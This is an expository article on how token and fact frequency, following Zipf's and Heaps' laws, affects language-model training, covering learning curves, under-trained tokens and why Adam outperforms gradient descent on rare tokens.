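# How language models learn rare tokens and rare facts

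## Tokens, facts and how unevenly they occur

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. A few words appear in nearly every sentence of that writing, while most of the words in a dictionary hardly appear at all. Facts are just as uneven. Many pages give the capital of France, but perhaps only one gives the opening hours of a village library. Researchers have studied how this imbalance affects learning, using simplified mathematical models of training and tests of real models on material whose frequency they could count.

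### How training works

Before training, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vocabulary is the list of all the tokens a model can read or predict, and its size is written d. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) examines one set of 14 models with tokenizers taken from existing systems. The smallest vocabulary had 259 entries, just over the 256 possible values of a byte, and the largest had about 250,000. Most had between 30,000 and 130,000.

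The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) explains step by step. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats. Each round adds an entry to the vocabulary, so "t" and "h" might become "th" and later "the". Common words end up as single tokens, while unusual ones remain split into several.

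The model is then trained to predict the next token. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and 10.8 if the model assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens. A word split into several tokens has a loss for each token. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Kim (2025) adds these losses together so that models with different vocabularies can be compared.

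In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch, which is a sample of the training text. The training program then computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) moved. An optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. Gradient descent moves each parameter against its gradient, by the gradient times the step size (η). It is called GD when each step uses all the data and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when each step uses a sampled batch. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, also keeps a running estimate of the recent size of each parameter's gradient and divides the update by that estimate. A parameter whose gradients are always small can therefore move about as far in a step as one whose gradients are always large.

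A token's frequency directly affects how the model learns to score it. The model computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) gives the gradient for a token's score as its predicted probability minus one if the token came next, and its predicted probability if it did not. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.001, the score gets an upward push of 0.999 when that token occurs and a downward push of 0.001 when another token occurs. Because a rare token seldom occurs, nearly all the pushes its score gets during training are small and downward.

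### Zipf's law

The standard description of the imbalance is Zipf's law, after the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf. Rank the tokens from commonest to rarest. The frequency of the token at rank k, meaning its share of the text, is then roughly

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{z\,k^{\alpha}}, \qquad z = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{1}{j^{\alpha}},$$

where the exponent α is close to 1 and z only makes the shares add up to one. With α = 1 the second token is half as common as the first and the hundredth is a hundredth as common.

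Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the exponent is 1. Then z is about 11.4, and the most common token makes up 8.8% of the text. The rest of the text breaks down as follows.

| Ranks | Share of the vocabulary | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.02% | 26% |
| 11–100 | 0.18% | 20% |
| 101–1,000 | 1.8% | 20% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 18% | 20% |
| 10,001–50,000 | 80% | 14% |

With an exponent of 1, the 100 most common tokens make up about 46% of the text and the 40,000 rarest about 14%. Each tenfold range of ranks, such as 1,000 to 10,000, holds about a fifth of the text. The tail is therefore heavy, meaning that rare tokens together make up a substantial share of the text even though each one is negligible. With an exponent of 2, the ten most common tokens alone would make up 94% of the text. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner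 and Bach, 2025) singles out an exponent of 1 as the awkward case because it combines a huge imbalance with a decline slow enough that the tail still matters.

The rarest token in the example has a frequency of about 1.8 in a million. Whether that counts as rare during training depends on the batch size. A batch of 4 million tokens contains it about 7 times, so every step includes some direct evidence about it. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a size Kar uses for illustration, it would appear about once every 140 steps.

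### Where real text departs from the law

Zipf's law is an approximation, and it fits worst at the two ends of the ranking. Berman and Stapleton note that the most common words are often more frequent than the law predicts, because English grammar constantly requires them. Among the rarest words, chance strongly affects which ones a given collection of text contains once, twice or never.

In large collections, the plot of frequency against rank (both on logarithmic scales) also tends to bend. *Languages cool as they expand* (2012) places the bend at a frequency of around one in 100,000. Words above it form a core vocabulary with an exponent near 1, and words below it form a tail with a different slope. *Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* (2016) reports exponents of 1.077 and 1.698 for the two segments in English books. Moving ten times further down the list therefore divides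 a word's frequency by about 12 in the upper segment and by about 50 in the lower one, so the rarest words are much rarer than a single straight line would predict.

Those are counts of whole words. Tokens from a language model's capped vocabulary have a flatter distribution. The most recent token counts are from October 2026, when Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, reported an exponent of 0.944 for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with a vocabulary of 50,257 and 2.1 billion tokens of text. They reported 0.935 for WikiText-2, a far smaller set of Wikipedia articles. Even these small differences from 1 shift weight towards the rare tokens. In the worked example, an exponent of 0.944 would cut the share of the 100 most common tokens from 46% to 38% and raise that of the 40,000 rarest from 14% to 18%.

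Kunstner and Bach ranked the tokens that come after each token in OpenWebText and found that these conditional frequencies also roughly follow 1/k. The order of the ranking changes from one token to the next, so a token that is common overall can be rare in a particular context.

The tokenizer probably accounts for part of the flatter slope. When it cuts a rare word into pieces, the word's occurrences go to entries that other words also use, and the steep lower end of the word distribution partly disappears. The size of this effect depends on the size of the vocabulary. With very few entries, nearly every one is common and the plot curves. He, Zeng and Jiang (2025), in *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law*, measured how well a straight line fits the plot, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The fit rose from 0.69 with 2,000 tokens to 0.94 with 30,000,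 then stayed about level up to 50,000. Berman and Stapleton found the same trend in a collection of film reviews, where the exponent moved towards 1 as byte-pair encoding made more merges.

Past a certain vocabulary size, extra entries are mostly rare tokens. Kim enlarged a vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens and looked at the 2,500 most common words, which make up 74.4% of FineWeb-Edu (a filtered web collection) and 75.5% of OpenWebText. At 24,000 tokens, more than 95% of those words were already single tokens. The entries added after that went to less common strings, and token frequencies grew steadily more uneven.

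Zipf's law is better taken as a description of the data than as a rule for designing tokenizers. He and colleagues treat a good fit to the law as a sign of a good tokenizer, and their English-language models scored best with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, about where the line had become straight. But the fit went on improving slightly up to 40,000 tokens while the scores slipped. Lopardo and colleagues later compared 159 models in nine languages and found that no measure of a tokenizer, including those based on Zipf's law, reliably predicted performance.

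Zipf's law is least accurate for the rarest tokens in a real vocabulary. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) counts how often each token in the vocabulary of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, occurs in 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. Under an exact Zipf's law, the rarest would occur about 16,000 times, but many of the tokens that researchers already knew to cause odd behaviour do not occur at all. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that token counts span ten orders of magnitude in the training data of OLMo, an open model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Zipf's law would predict a span of fewer than five.

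Land and Bartolo call a vocabulary entry an under-trained token if it occurred too seldom in training for the model to handle it properly. Two features of tokenizers explain many of these entries. First, developers usually build the vocabulary from a smaller sample of text than the model's training data, so a string can be frequent in the sample and absent from the training data. Second, byte-pair encoding keeps its intermediate products. GPT-2's vocabulary includes the username "TheNitromeFan" as a single token, and also "TheNitrome", an intermediate step in building it. Once the longer token exists, the shorter one almost never appears by itself, but it stays in the vocabulary. Newer vocabularies also contain under-trained tokens. In StarCoder2, a model for writing computer code, 44% of under-trained tokens come from variable names and their parts, according to *From Where Words Come* (2026),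 which attributes such entries to the excessive influence of large code repositories on the tokenizer.

How rare a token is also depends on the collection of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares token frequencies across several training sets and finds that occurrences are spread somewhat more widely and evenly in Common Crawl, a general scrape of the web, than in the others. The test texts covered a wider range of tokens than any of the training sets. A token's frequency in one collection is only a rough guide to its frequency in a different collection used to train a model.

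### Why the supply of new words does not run out

Under Heaps' law, a companion to Zipf's law, the number of distinct words keeps growing as a text gets longer, but more slowly than the text. It rises in proportion to the text's length raised to a power β between 0 and 1. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) gives 0.8 as a typical estimate of β for collections of about a million words. At that value, ten times as much text contains about six times as many distinct words.

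In the simplest theory β is 1/α, so the two laws describe the same distribution. But an α of 1 would then make β equal to 1 as well, which does not quite match the measured values. Dębowski lists bent rank plots among the complications. *Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* also reports that β falls as the collection grows, so new words appear less and less often.

A language model's vocabulary, by contrast, is fixed at d entries. New words keep appearing in the training text, but as new combinations of existing tokens. More data therefore increases the count of every token that occurs in the text, while also adding words that occur only once or twice.

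### Rare tokens, rare words and rare facts

The string " SolidGoldMagikarp", including its leading space, is a single, rare token in GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-J and Phi-2, two later models that reuse this vocabulary, fail to handle it. Land and Bartolo did not find the same failure in GPT-2 itself, and they suggest that the later models' training data differed more from the text used to build the tokenizer than GPT-2's did.

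A rare word can be made up entirely of common tokens. "Unbirthday", Lewis Carroll's word for any day that isn't your birthday, seldom appears in print, but a tokenizer might well split it into "un", "birth" and "day". All three tokens are common in other text, but they rarely appear in that sequence in the training data.

A rare fact can be expressed entirely in common words. Consider the sentence "The library in our village closes at four on Wednesdays." A model trained on billions of tokens will have seen each of these words very often and will easily predict most of the sentence. The fact matters at only one position, after "closes at", where the model must prefer "four" to "five" or "six" for this particular library. Whether it learns to do so depends far less on how often "four" occurs in the training data than on how many passages mention the library together with its closing time,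 and there may be only one.

Such cases are plentiful because a fact is a combination of tokens, and combinations are much rarer than their parts. Two tokens that each make up one ten-thousandth of the text are fairly common, and would rank around 900th in the worked example. If tokens occurred independently, one would follow the other only once in 100 million tokens. Real text is not random in this way, but the same pattern holds.

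An exposure is one occurrence of a token or fact in the training data. Rare items get fewer exposures in a given stretch of training, so a token that appears once in 140 steps could easily need more steps to learn than "the", even if each exposure had the same effect. A rare item might also need more exposures than a common one before the model predicts it well, or the model might never predict it as well as a common one, however long training lasts. People who say that language models learn rare things slowly may mean any of these. The question is which of them are true of rare tokens, which are true of rare facts, and why.

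## What "learned more slowly" means, and what learning curves show

Comparing how fast a model learns two tokens requires a rule for when it has learned one, and a unit for counting until then. The usual rule is to follow the loss on the token through training and set a threshold. The model has acquired the token at the first step where the loss falls below that threshold. If this happens at step T, and each step uses a batch of B tokens, the number of exposures up to then is about

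$$n = \pi B T,$$

where π is the token's frequency. A token is slow per step if its T is larger than a common token's, and slow per exposure if its n is larger.

Here are two made-up tokens in training with batches of 100,000 tokens.

| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Exposures per step | 100 | 1 |
| Step of acquisition | 200 | 5,000 |
| Exposures by that step | 20,000 | 5,000 |

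The rare token appears one-hundredth as often as the common one, so although the model takes 25 times as many steps to learn it, it needs only a quarter as many exposures. Learning would be slower per exposure only if the model needed more than 20,000 steps to learn the rare token.

People often confuse learning speed with final loss, stability and forgetting. Final loss is the loss at the end of training. Stability is how closely models agree on a token when they differ only in their random starting parameters and data order. Forgetting is a rise in the loss after it has fallen. These four measures are not interchangeable. For example, a model can reach its best loss on a token early and still predict that token badly.

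### Learning curves for a million tokens

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, measured speed, final loss, stability and forgetting for individual tokens. They trained a small model with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters five times on 5.1 billion tokens of English web text. Each run had a million steps of about 33,000 tokens, so the model went through the text more than six times. They saved 222 checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training) per run and computed each one's loss on a million tokens from passages held out of training. They scored each token in one particular passage because the same word can be easy to predict in one sentence and hard in another.

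They call the loss surprisal and measure it in bits, using base-2 logarithms. Guessing at random among their 50,000 tokens gives a surprisal of 15.6 bits.

For each token, they fitted a smooth curve to the surprisal during training. The age of acquisition is the logarithm of the step at which this curve first falls halfway from 15.6 bits to its lowest point. If the lowest point is 2 bits, the model acquires the token at 8.8 bits, and if it is 13 bits, at 14.3 bits. Forgettability is the sum of all the rises in the curve, each measured from a low point to the next peak. Final surprisal is the average over the last quarter of training. They measured stability by the standard deviation over that last quarter and by the distance between the curves from different runs.

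They then tested how well six features of the token and its context predicted each measure. The table shows the share of the variation that token frequency explains alone, the share that two other features add, and the total for all six. The 5-gram probability is how likely the token is given only the four tokens before it, estimated from counts in the training data.

| Measure | Frequency alone | Added by 5-gram probability | Added by part of speech | All six features |
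|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | 76.3% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 78.1% |
| Final surprisal | 26.8% | 32.5% | 0.9% | 61.2% |
| Variability late in training | 24.8% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 31.5% |
| Variability across runs | 19.5% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 28.1% |
| Forgettability | 8.3% | 14.9% | 2.8% | 27.2% |

Frequent tokens did better on all five measures, but frequency mattered far more for when the model acquired a token than for the other four. Forgetting depended more on how likely the token was given the words just before it than on frequency. None of the other three features (the length of the context, how common its words were, and the variety of contexts in which the token appears) added more than 1.2 percentage points to any measure. Longer contexts went with lower final surprisal, but also with later acquisition and more forgetting.

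The small differences between parts of speech show that words learned later can end with lower loss. With other features held equal, the models acquired nouns later than verbs, but the final surprisal of nouns was about half a bit lower. The models acquired interjections earliest, and these ended with higher surprisal than nouns.

The 76% figure concerns steps and does not show whether rare tokens need more exposures. If all tokens needed the same number of exposures, a token ten times rarer would take ten times as many steps, and a plot of age of acquisition against frequency on logarithmic scales would have a slope of −1. A steeper slope would mean that rare tokens need more exposures, and a shallower one that they need fewer. The 76% is the share of variation explained, which measures how closely the tokens follow a line, not its slope.

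### From word counts to context

Chang and colleagues also describe the order in which the models learn. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", commas and full stops. By about step 1,000, the models' surprisals were closest to those that token frequency alone would give. They then came closest to predictions based on the one preceding token, and later on the preceding two, three and four. Chang and colleagues summarise that the models learn n-grams (sequences of n tokens) early, then gradually refine the rarer ones with the help of longer contexts.

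Many individual curves had sudden drops or rises that recurred from run to run. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than 99.93% of the other curves were. Each run used the data in a different order, so particular batches cannot explain the timing. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others.

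Because of this progression, a token's surprisal can rise during training for reasons other than forgetting. As a model moves from relying on word counts to using context, it lowers the probability of tokens that fit the context poorly. If one of those tokens comes next, its surprisal is higher than before, even though the model's predictions have improved overall.

The halfway rule for age of acquisition counts some tokens as learned very early even though the models hardly learned them. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were among the 1% least likely given the four tokens before them and also among the 1% with the earliest ages of acquisition. For 89% of these, surprisal reached its minimum in the first 1,000 steps and later rose substantially. For 96%, it never fell more than 5% below the level of random guessing.

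### Evidence from larger models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm the main pattern well beyond 124 million parameters. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers (the standard design) and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. All of them first matched the frequencies of single words, then those of longer and longer n-grams, up to five words. The larger models later moved further from the simple word counts than the smaller ones did.

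Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the link between frequency and timing in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token in a validation set. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, dropped over a fairly short stretch of training, and levelled off again. They defined the learning time as the middle of the drop, so they did not have to measure from random guessing as Chang and colleagues did. More frequent tokens were still learned earlier on average, with only slight local exceptions. Tokens that depend on long contexts and tokens in computer code were also learned later on average, so low frequency is not the only thing associated with late learning.

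The relationship between frequency and learning speed is weaker on some other measures. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) followed ALBERT, a model that fills in hidden words. ALBERT learned the tokens ranked 50 to 99 in frequency sooner than less common ones, but there was no clear order between those ranked 300 to 349 and those ranked 1,550 to 1,599. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) compares several definitions of when a model has learned a word. Frequency was the best predictor under most of them, but under one it was notably weak by itself.

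A stronger version of the stability result also holds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared separately trained copies of Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. They measured how much the copies' full probability distributions differed at each position. The copies ended up with similar predictions where the next token was frequent, but where it was infrequent, their predictions differed more than they had before training, when every copy gave all tokens nearly equal probability. Loss on infrequent tokens still fell almost steadily during training, so the copies were improving in different ways.

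### Slow learning or harder prediction

Rare tokens have a higher loss than common ones for most of training and at the end of it. Slower learning may explain part of this gap, but there are two other reasons for it.

Rare tokens have a much higher loss than common ones when the model starts learning from context. A new model gives every token about the same probability, but within the first thousand steps or so it learns the frequencies, and the loss on each token moves towards minus the logarithm of its frequency. That is about 4 bits for a token that makes up 5% of the text, and about 20 bits for one that makes up a millionth, which is worse than random guessing among 50,000 tokens. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), an earlier paper by two of the researchers behind the million-token study, shows that the surprisal of "lollipop" moved to the level set by its frequency,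 even though that was worse than chance. The model then has to use context to reduce the loss much further for a rare token.

The other reason is that text is never fully predictable. Many nouns could follow "She handed him a", and even a perfect model would have a substantial loss there. Rare words probably turn up more often where there are many alternatives.

To separate slowness from difficulty, we would compare the model's loss with that of a perfect model, which gives every token its true probability in context. The difference is the excess loss, which training could still remove. Suppose the loss on a rare token has fallen from 20 bits to 8, and a perfect model would have a loss of 7. Training has removed 12 of the 13 removable bits, or 92%. If the loss on a common token has fallen from 5 bits to 2, and a perfect model would have a loss of 1, training has removed only 75%. The model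 has therefore learned a larger share of what it can learn about the rare token, even though its loss on that token is four times as high.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used text from a trained language model as an artificial language in which they could compute the true probability of any sentence. They trained new models on a million of its sentences and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones. On the training sentences, the error vanished around the fifth pass through the data, at almost the same time for probable and improbable sentences. Nearly every sentence in such a sample occurs just once per pass, so the models learned improbable sentences about as fast as probable ones when they saw both about equally often. On new sentences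 from the same language, the models gave probabilities that were too low, and the error was worst for the least probable sentences. More training data reduced this error but did not remove it. The experiment tested whole sentences rather than tokens, but it showed that the models underestimated rare material in a way that the material's difficulty cannot explain.

Another approach is to change a token's frequency while keeping everything else about it the same. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave every token in a vocabulary of 16,000 a duplicate, and chose between the two at random each time the token occurred. Each version was half as frequent as the original token but had the same meaning and contexts. To keep the comparison fair, they added the two versions' probabilities together when scoring the model. The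 model needed about 17% more data to do as well as before, whereas it would have needed twice as much if it learned each version only from its own exposures. Most of what it learned about one version carried over to the other, and their internal representations became similar, especially for frequent tokens. Real rare tokens have no exact duplicate, so they may benefit less from what the model learns about other tokens.

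Kim's experiments with larger vocabularies allow a similar comparison, because the words in the test text stay the same and only their division into tokens changes. As the vocabulary grew, the loss fell on the 2,500 most common words and rose on the 20,000 rarest. A perfect model's loss on a word does not depend on how the tokenizer splits it, so the rise means that the model predicted the rare words less well. Kim found this in a model with 85 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens and again in a model with 450 million parameters. It probably happens because a larger vocabulary replaces combinations of common pieces with single rare tokens.

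Excess loss also helps in comparing models with children. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a growth curve to vocabulary records for 1,841 children. An exponent of 1 means that each exposure counts as much as the one before, and a higher exponent means that later exposures count for more. The average exponents for children were between 10.6 and 13.3. For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the exponents for individual words clustered around 1. Each increase in training data also removed a constant proportion of the models' remaining excess loss, whereas in children the proportion grew. Unlike children, language models do not seem to need fewer exposures to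 learn each new word as their learning progresses.

### Using rare words correctly

A test can also cancel out much of the difficulty by comparing two sentences that contain the same rare word, one correct and one not. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) built such a test, LT-Swap, for two training sets, one of 10 million words and one of 100 million. They counted how often each noun and verb occurred, from never to more than 512 times, and had a large language model write sentences with them. They then swapped words between two sentences to make incorrect versions, such as a boat sleeping on a mat and a cat sailing on the sea. A model passes if it gives the correct sentences a higher probability, and guessing scores 50%.

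The test has three parts. WordSwap checks meaning, as in the example. InflectionSwap swaps one form of a word for another, such as "sleep" for "sleeping". AgreementSwap checks grammatical agreement, such as "the strategist analyzes" against "the strategists analyzes". Algayres and colleagues tested eight types of model on each training set. The table shows the average drop in accuracy from the most frequent words to the rarest.

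| Part of the test | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| WordSwap | 31.9 points | 29.1 points |
| InflectionSwap | 19.9 points | 17.5 points |
| AgreementSwap | 12.6 points | 7.9 points |

Rarity reduced the models' accuracy on meaning much more than on grammar. Grammatical agreement often depends on an ending like "-s", which a tokenizer may split off as a common token. Accuracy was still clearly above chance on words that occurred only once. Algayres and colleagues suggest that the models either inferred the meaning from the word's pieces or learned something useful from a single update.

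LT-Swap also gives some direct evidence on exposures. A word that occurs four times in 100 million words has the same number of exposures as one that occurs four times in 10 million, but a tenth of the frequency. On words with the same low count, models trained on the larger set scored higher. A model seems to learn more from each exposure to a rare word when it has learned more about the rest of the language. One exception was a model that Algayres and colleagues trained with whole words as tokens. On words that occurred once, it fell to chance with the larger training set but not with the smaller one. They suspect that a model of fixed size forgets such words when it has more text to learn from.

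White and Arase tested much larger models on grammar alone in *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation* (March 2026). They started from BLiMP, an established set of sentence pairs in which one sentence has a grammatical error, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with words from chosen frequency ranges. For example, "Irene hired that man" might become "Irene revitalized that procurator", and the incorrect version would have "those" instead of "that". The most common replacements occur about 4,000 to 100,000 times per billion words of English, and the rarest about 16 to 100 times per billion.

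Rarer words made whole sentences much less probable, but the models' preference for the grammatical version hardly changed. Between the most common and the rarest replacements, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 75.3% to 74.9% for Mistral-7B. The two smaller Llama models lost about 2 points each. All four models had already lost about 7 points when White and Arase replaced the original words, even with common ones. White and Arase attribute part of that loss to the odd sentences this produced. As the replacements became rarer, accuracy on agreement between a noun and a word like "this" or "those" fell by 3.6 points on average, while accuracy on subject-verb agreement did not fall.

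Even the rarest words in this test appear many times in the models' training data. Modern models commonly train on trillions of words, and a word that occurs 16 times per billion would occur about 16,000 times in a trillion, while in LT-Swap any word with more than 512 occurrences counts as frequent.

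## Why gradient descent is slow on rare tokens and Adam less so

The loss is an average over all the text, so a rare token contributes only a tiny share of the gradient. Under gradient descent, the parameters that matter mainly for that token therefore move slowly. Adam scales the updates in a way that largely cancels this disadvantage. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a key reason why Adam trains language models so much better than gradient descent.

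### A model simple enough to solve by hand

Kunstner and colleagues start with a deliberately crude model. Each token k has one parameter, w_k, whose best value is 0, and the loss on the token is half the square of that parameter. The average loss weights each token by its frequency:

$$L = \sum_{k} \pi_k \,\tfrac{1}{2} w_k^2.$$

The gradient for w_k is π_k w_k, so a step of gradient descent multiplies w_k by 1 − ηπ_k. After t steps,

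$$w_k(t) = (1-\eta\pi_k)^t\, w_k(0).$$

Suppose η is 1 and two tokens have frequencies of 0.1 and 0.00001. Each step removes 10% of the remaining error on the common token, so that error halves in about 7 steps. For the rare token, each step removes 0.001%, and halving the error takes about 69,000 steps.

The number of exposures is nearly the same. With batches of 100,000 tokens, the common token occurs 10,000 times per step and the rare one once. Halving the error takes about 66,000 exposures for the common token (the exact figure is 6.6 steps) and 69,000 for the rare one. When ηπ is small, halving takes about 0.69/(ηπ) steps of πB exposures each, so the frequency cancels:

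$$n \approx \frac{0.69}{\eta\pi}\times \pi B = \frac{0.69\,B}{\eta}.$$

In this model, then, gradient descent is slow on rare tokens per step but not per exposure.

A larger step size speeds up learning for both tokens, but all tokens share one step size, and the most common token limits how large it can be. At η = 10, the common token reaches its best value in a single step. Above 10 it overshoots, and above 20 each overshoot is bigger than the last, so training diverges. In general, these limits are 1/π₁ and 2/π₁, where π₁ is the frequency of the most common token. Even at η = 10, the rare token needs about 6,900 steps to halve its error.

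Sign descent, the simplified stand-in for Adam, moves every parameter towards its best value by the step size η, whatever the token's frequency. If the parameters for the common and rare tokens both start at 1 and η is 0.01, both halve in 50 steps. By then the common token has had 500,000 exposures and the rare one 50. But unless η shrinks, each parameter ends up stepping back and forth across its best value instead of settling.

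In real models, unlike in the quadratic, tokens compete for probability. Kunstner and colleagues prove a similar result for a small model with a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, where each token always follows its own distinct context. They assume infinitely small training steps. Under gradient descent, the loss on token k eventually falls in proportion to 1/(π_k t). The product π_k t is proportional to the number of exposures, so the losses on common and rare tokens fall along the same curve when plotted against exposures. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the token's frequency. Kunstner and colleagues call this setting oversimplified and point out that it favours sign descent, because each parameter affects only one context.

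### When all tokens share a context

Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, study a case with more competition. Their model ignores context and only has to learn how common each token is. The gradient for a token's score is the model's probability for that token minus its true frequency. Both numbers are tiny for a rare token, so the gradient can be tiny even when the score is far from its correct value.

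Their proof that gradient descent is slow compares pairs of tokens in which one is twice as common as the other. In the earlier 50,000-token vocabulary, the tokens ranked 20,000 and 40,000 are such a pair, with frequencies of 4.4 and 2.2 per million. To give the first token twice the probability of the second, the model must score it 0.69 higher. The two scores start equal, and with η = 1 each step widens the gap by at most the difference in frequency, 2.2 millionths, so reaching 0.69 takes more than 300,000 steps. Raising η does not help much, because gradient descent becomes unstable near the solution once η is well above the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 11 here. Yadav and colleagues prove that sign descent avoids this bottleneck.

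They could not prove the same for Adam, although it also did well in their experiments. Existing theory bounds Adam's speed using the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as a parameter changes. In the quadratic, the curvature for each token equals its frequency. With a softmax, the curvature depends on the probability the model currently gives the token, so a worst-case bound must allow for high curvature on every token, however rare.

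Kunstner and colleagues suggest why Adam may avoid this worst case. At the start of training, the curvature is about the same for every token. As the model learns to give each token a high probability where it belongs and a low one elsewhere, both the gradient and the curvature for that token's parameters become roughly proportional to its frequency. Adam divides by the size of the gradient, which then has nearly the same effect as dividing by the curvature and gives each token a suitable step. They found this correlation between gradient and curvature along Adam's path in a softmax linear model. Reversing the sign of every parameter produced the opposite correlation, so it is not a general property of the loss.

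### Experiments on text and images

In their main experiment, Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT2-Small on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency and split them into ten groups, each making up about 10% of the text, so the first group contained a few very common tokens and the last contained many rare ones. SGD reduced the loss on the common groups but made little or no progress on the rare ones, while Adam made progress on all ten. After 15,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, SGD's loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training. The results on held-out text were similar.

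Text has other peculiarities besides uneven frequencies, so Kunstner and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect with images, where labels play the role of tokens. They used a version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ten labels and about 5,000 images per label. They copied images, added one of 1,024 small barcodes to a corner of each copy, and treated each combination of digit and barcode as a new label. This gave 10,240 rare labels with five images each, so about half the images had common labels and half had rare ones. When each step used the whole dataset, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves.

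When Kunstner and colleagues trained the same network on the barcoded images alone, where all labels were equally rare, both optimizers reached negligible error within 200 steps. The images were therefore not inherently hard to learn. A label with five images became hard for gradient descent only when it shared a step size with labels that had a thousand times as many.

They found a similar contrast with ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on two subsets of about 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. SGD and Adam performed about equally well when every label had 10 images. When the kth most common label had a number of images proportional to 1/k, SGD did worse than Adam, mostly on the rare labels.

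The effect appears even when the inputs have no relationship to the labels. Kunstner and colleagues trained a softmax linear model on random inputs, with 4,095 labels assigned at random and heavy-tailed label frequencies. The model had enough parameters to memorize the data, but gradient descent memorized the rare labels much more slowly than Adam did. In a smaller version, gradient descent eventually fit all the data, but the loss on the rarest labels took more than 1,000 steps to fall below its starting value.

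Rare tokens lagged even when every step used all the data, as in the MNIST and linear experiments and a run with a one-layer transformer on a small set of text. The lag therefore isn't explained by sampling noise from SGD seeing rare tokens only in some batches. Kunstner and colleagues also compared sign descent with normalized gradient descent, which fixes the overall length of each update but keeps the gradient's direction. Normalization helped somewhat, but sign descent came much closer to Adam on rare tokens, so the relative size of the updates to different parameters matters most.

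If the low weight of rare tokens in the loss is the problem, raising that weight should help. Kunstner and colleagues tested this on four of their tasks. SGD improved on all four when they multiplied each token's or label's loss by 1/√π, where π is its frequency. Multiplying by 1/π, which cancels frequency completely, helped on two tasks but could do harm on the other two. Weights this strong change the training objective, so reducing the reweighted loss may not reduce the original one. Reweighting the loss did not improve Adam.

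### Why a heavy tail hurts the average

Slow learning of a rare category need not affect the average loss much. Suppose 99% of the examples belong to one category and 1% to another, and the loss on each starts at 1. If the model learns the first category perfectly and the second not at all, the average loss falls to 0.01.

Text has no such majority. In the example vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that learned only the 100 most common would make no progress on 54% of the text. The quadratic gives an idea of how long learning the rest would take. With η at 1/π₁, ηπ_k is 1/k under Zipf's law, so halving the error on the token at rank k takes about 0.69k steps, or 69 steps at rank 100 and 6,900 at rank 10,000. The average loss falls quickly at first and then slowly, and the slowdown is worse with a larger vocabulary.

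### Smaller batches

Smaller batches may also help. In the quadratic, halving the error takes about 0.69B/η exposures, so reducing the batch size B reduces the exposures needed, provided that η does not have to shrink by as large a factor.

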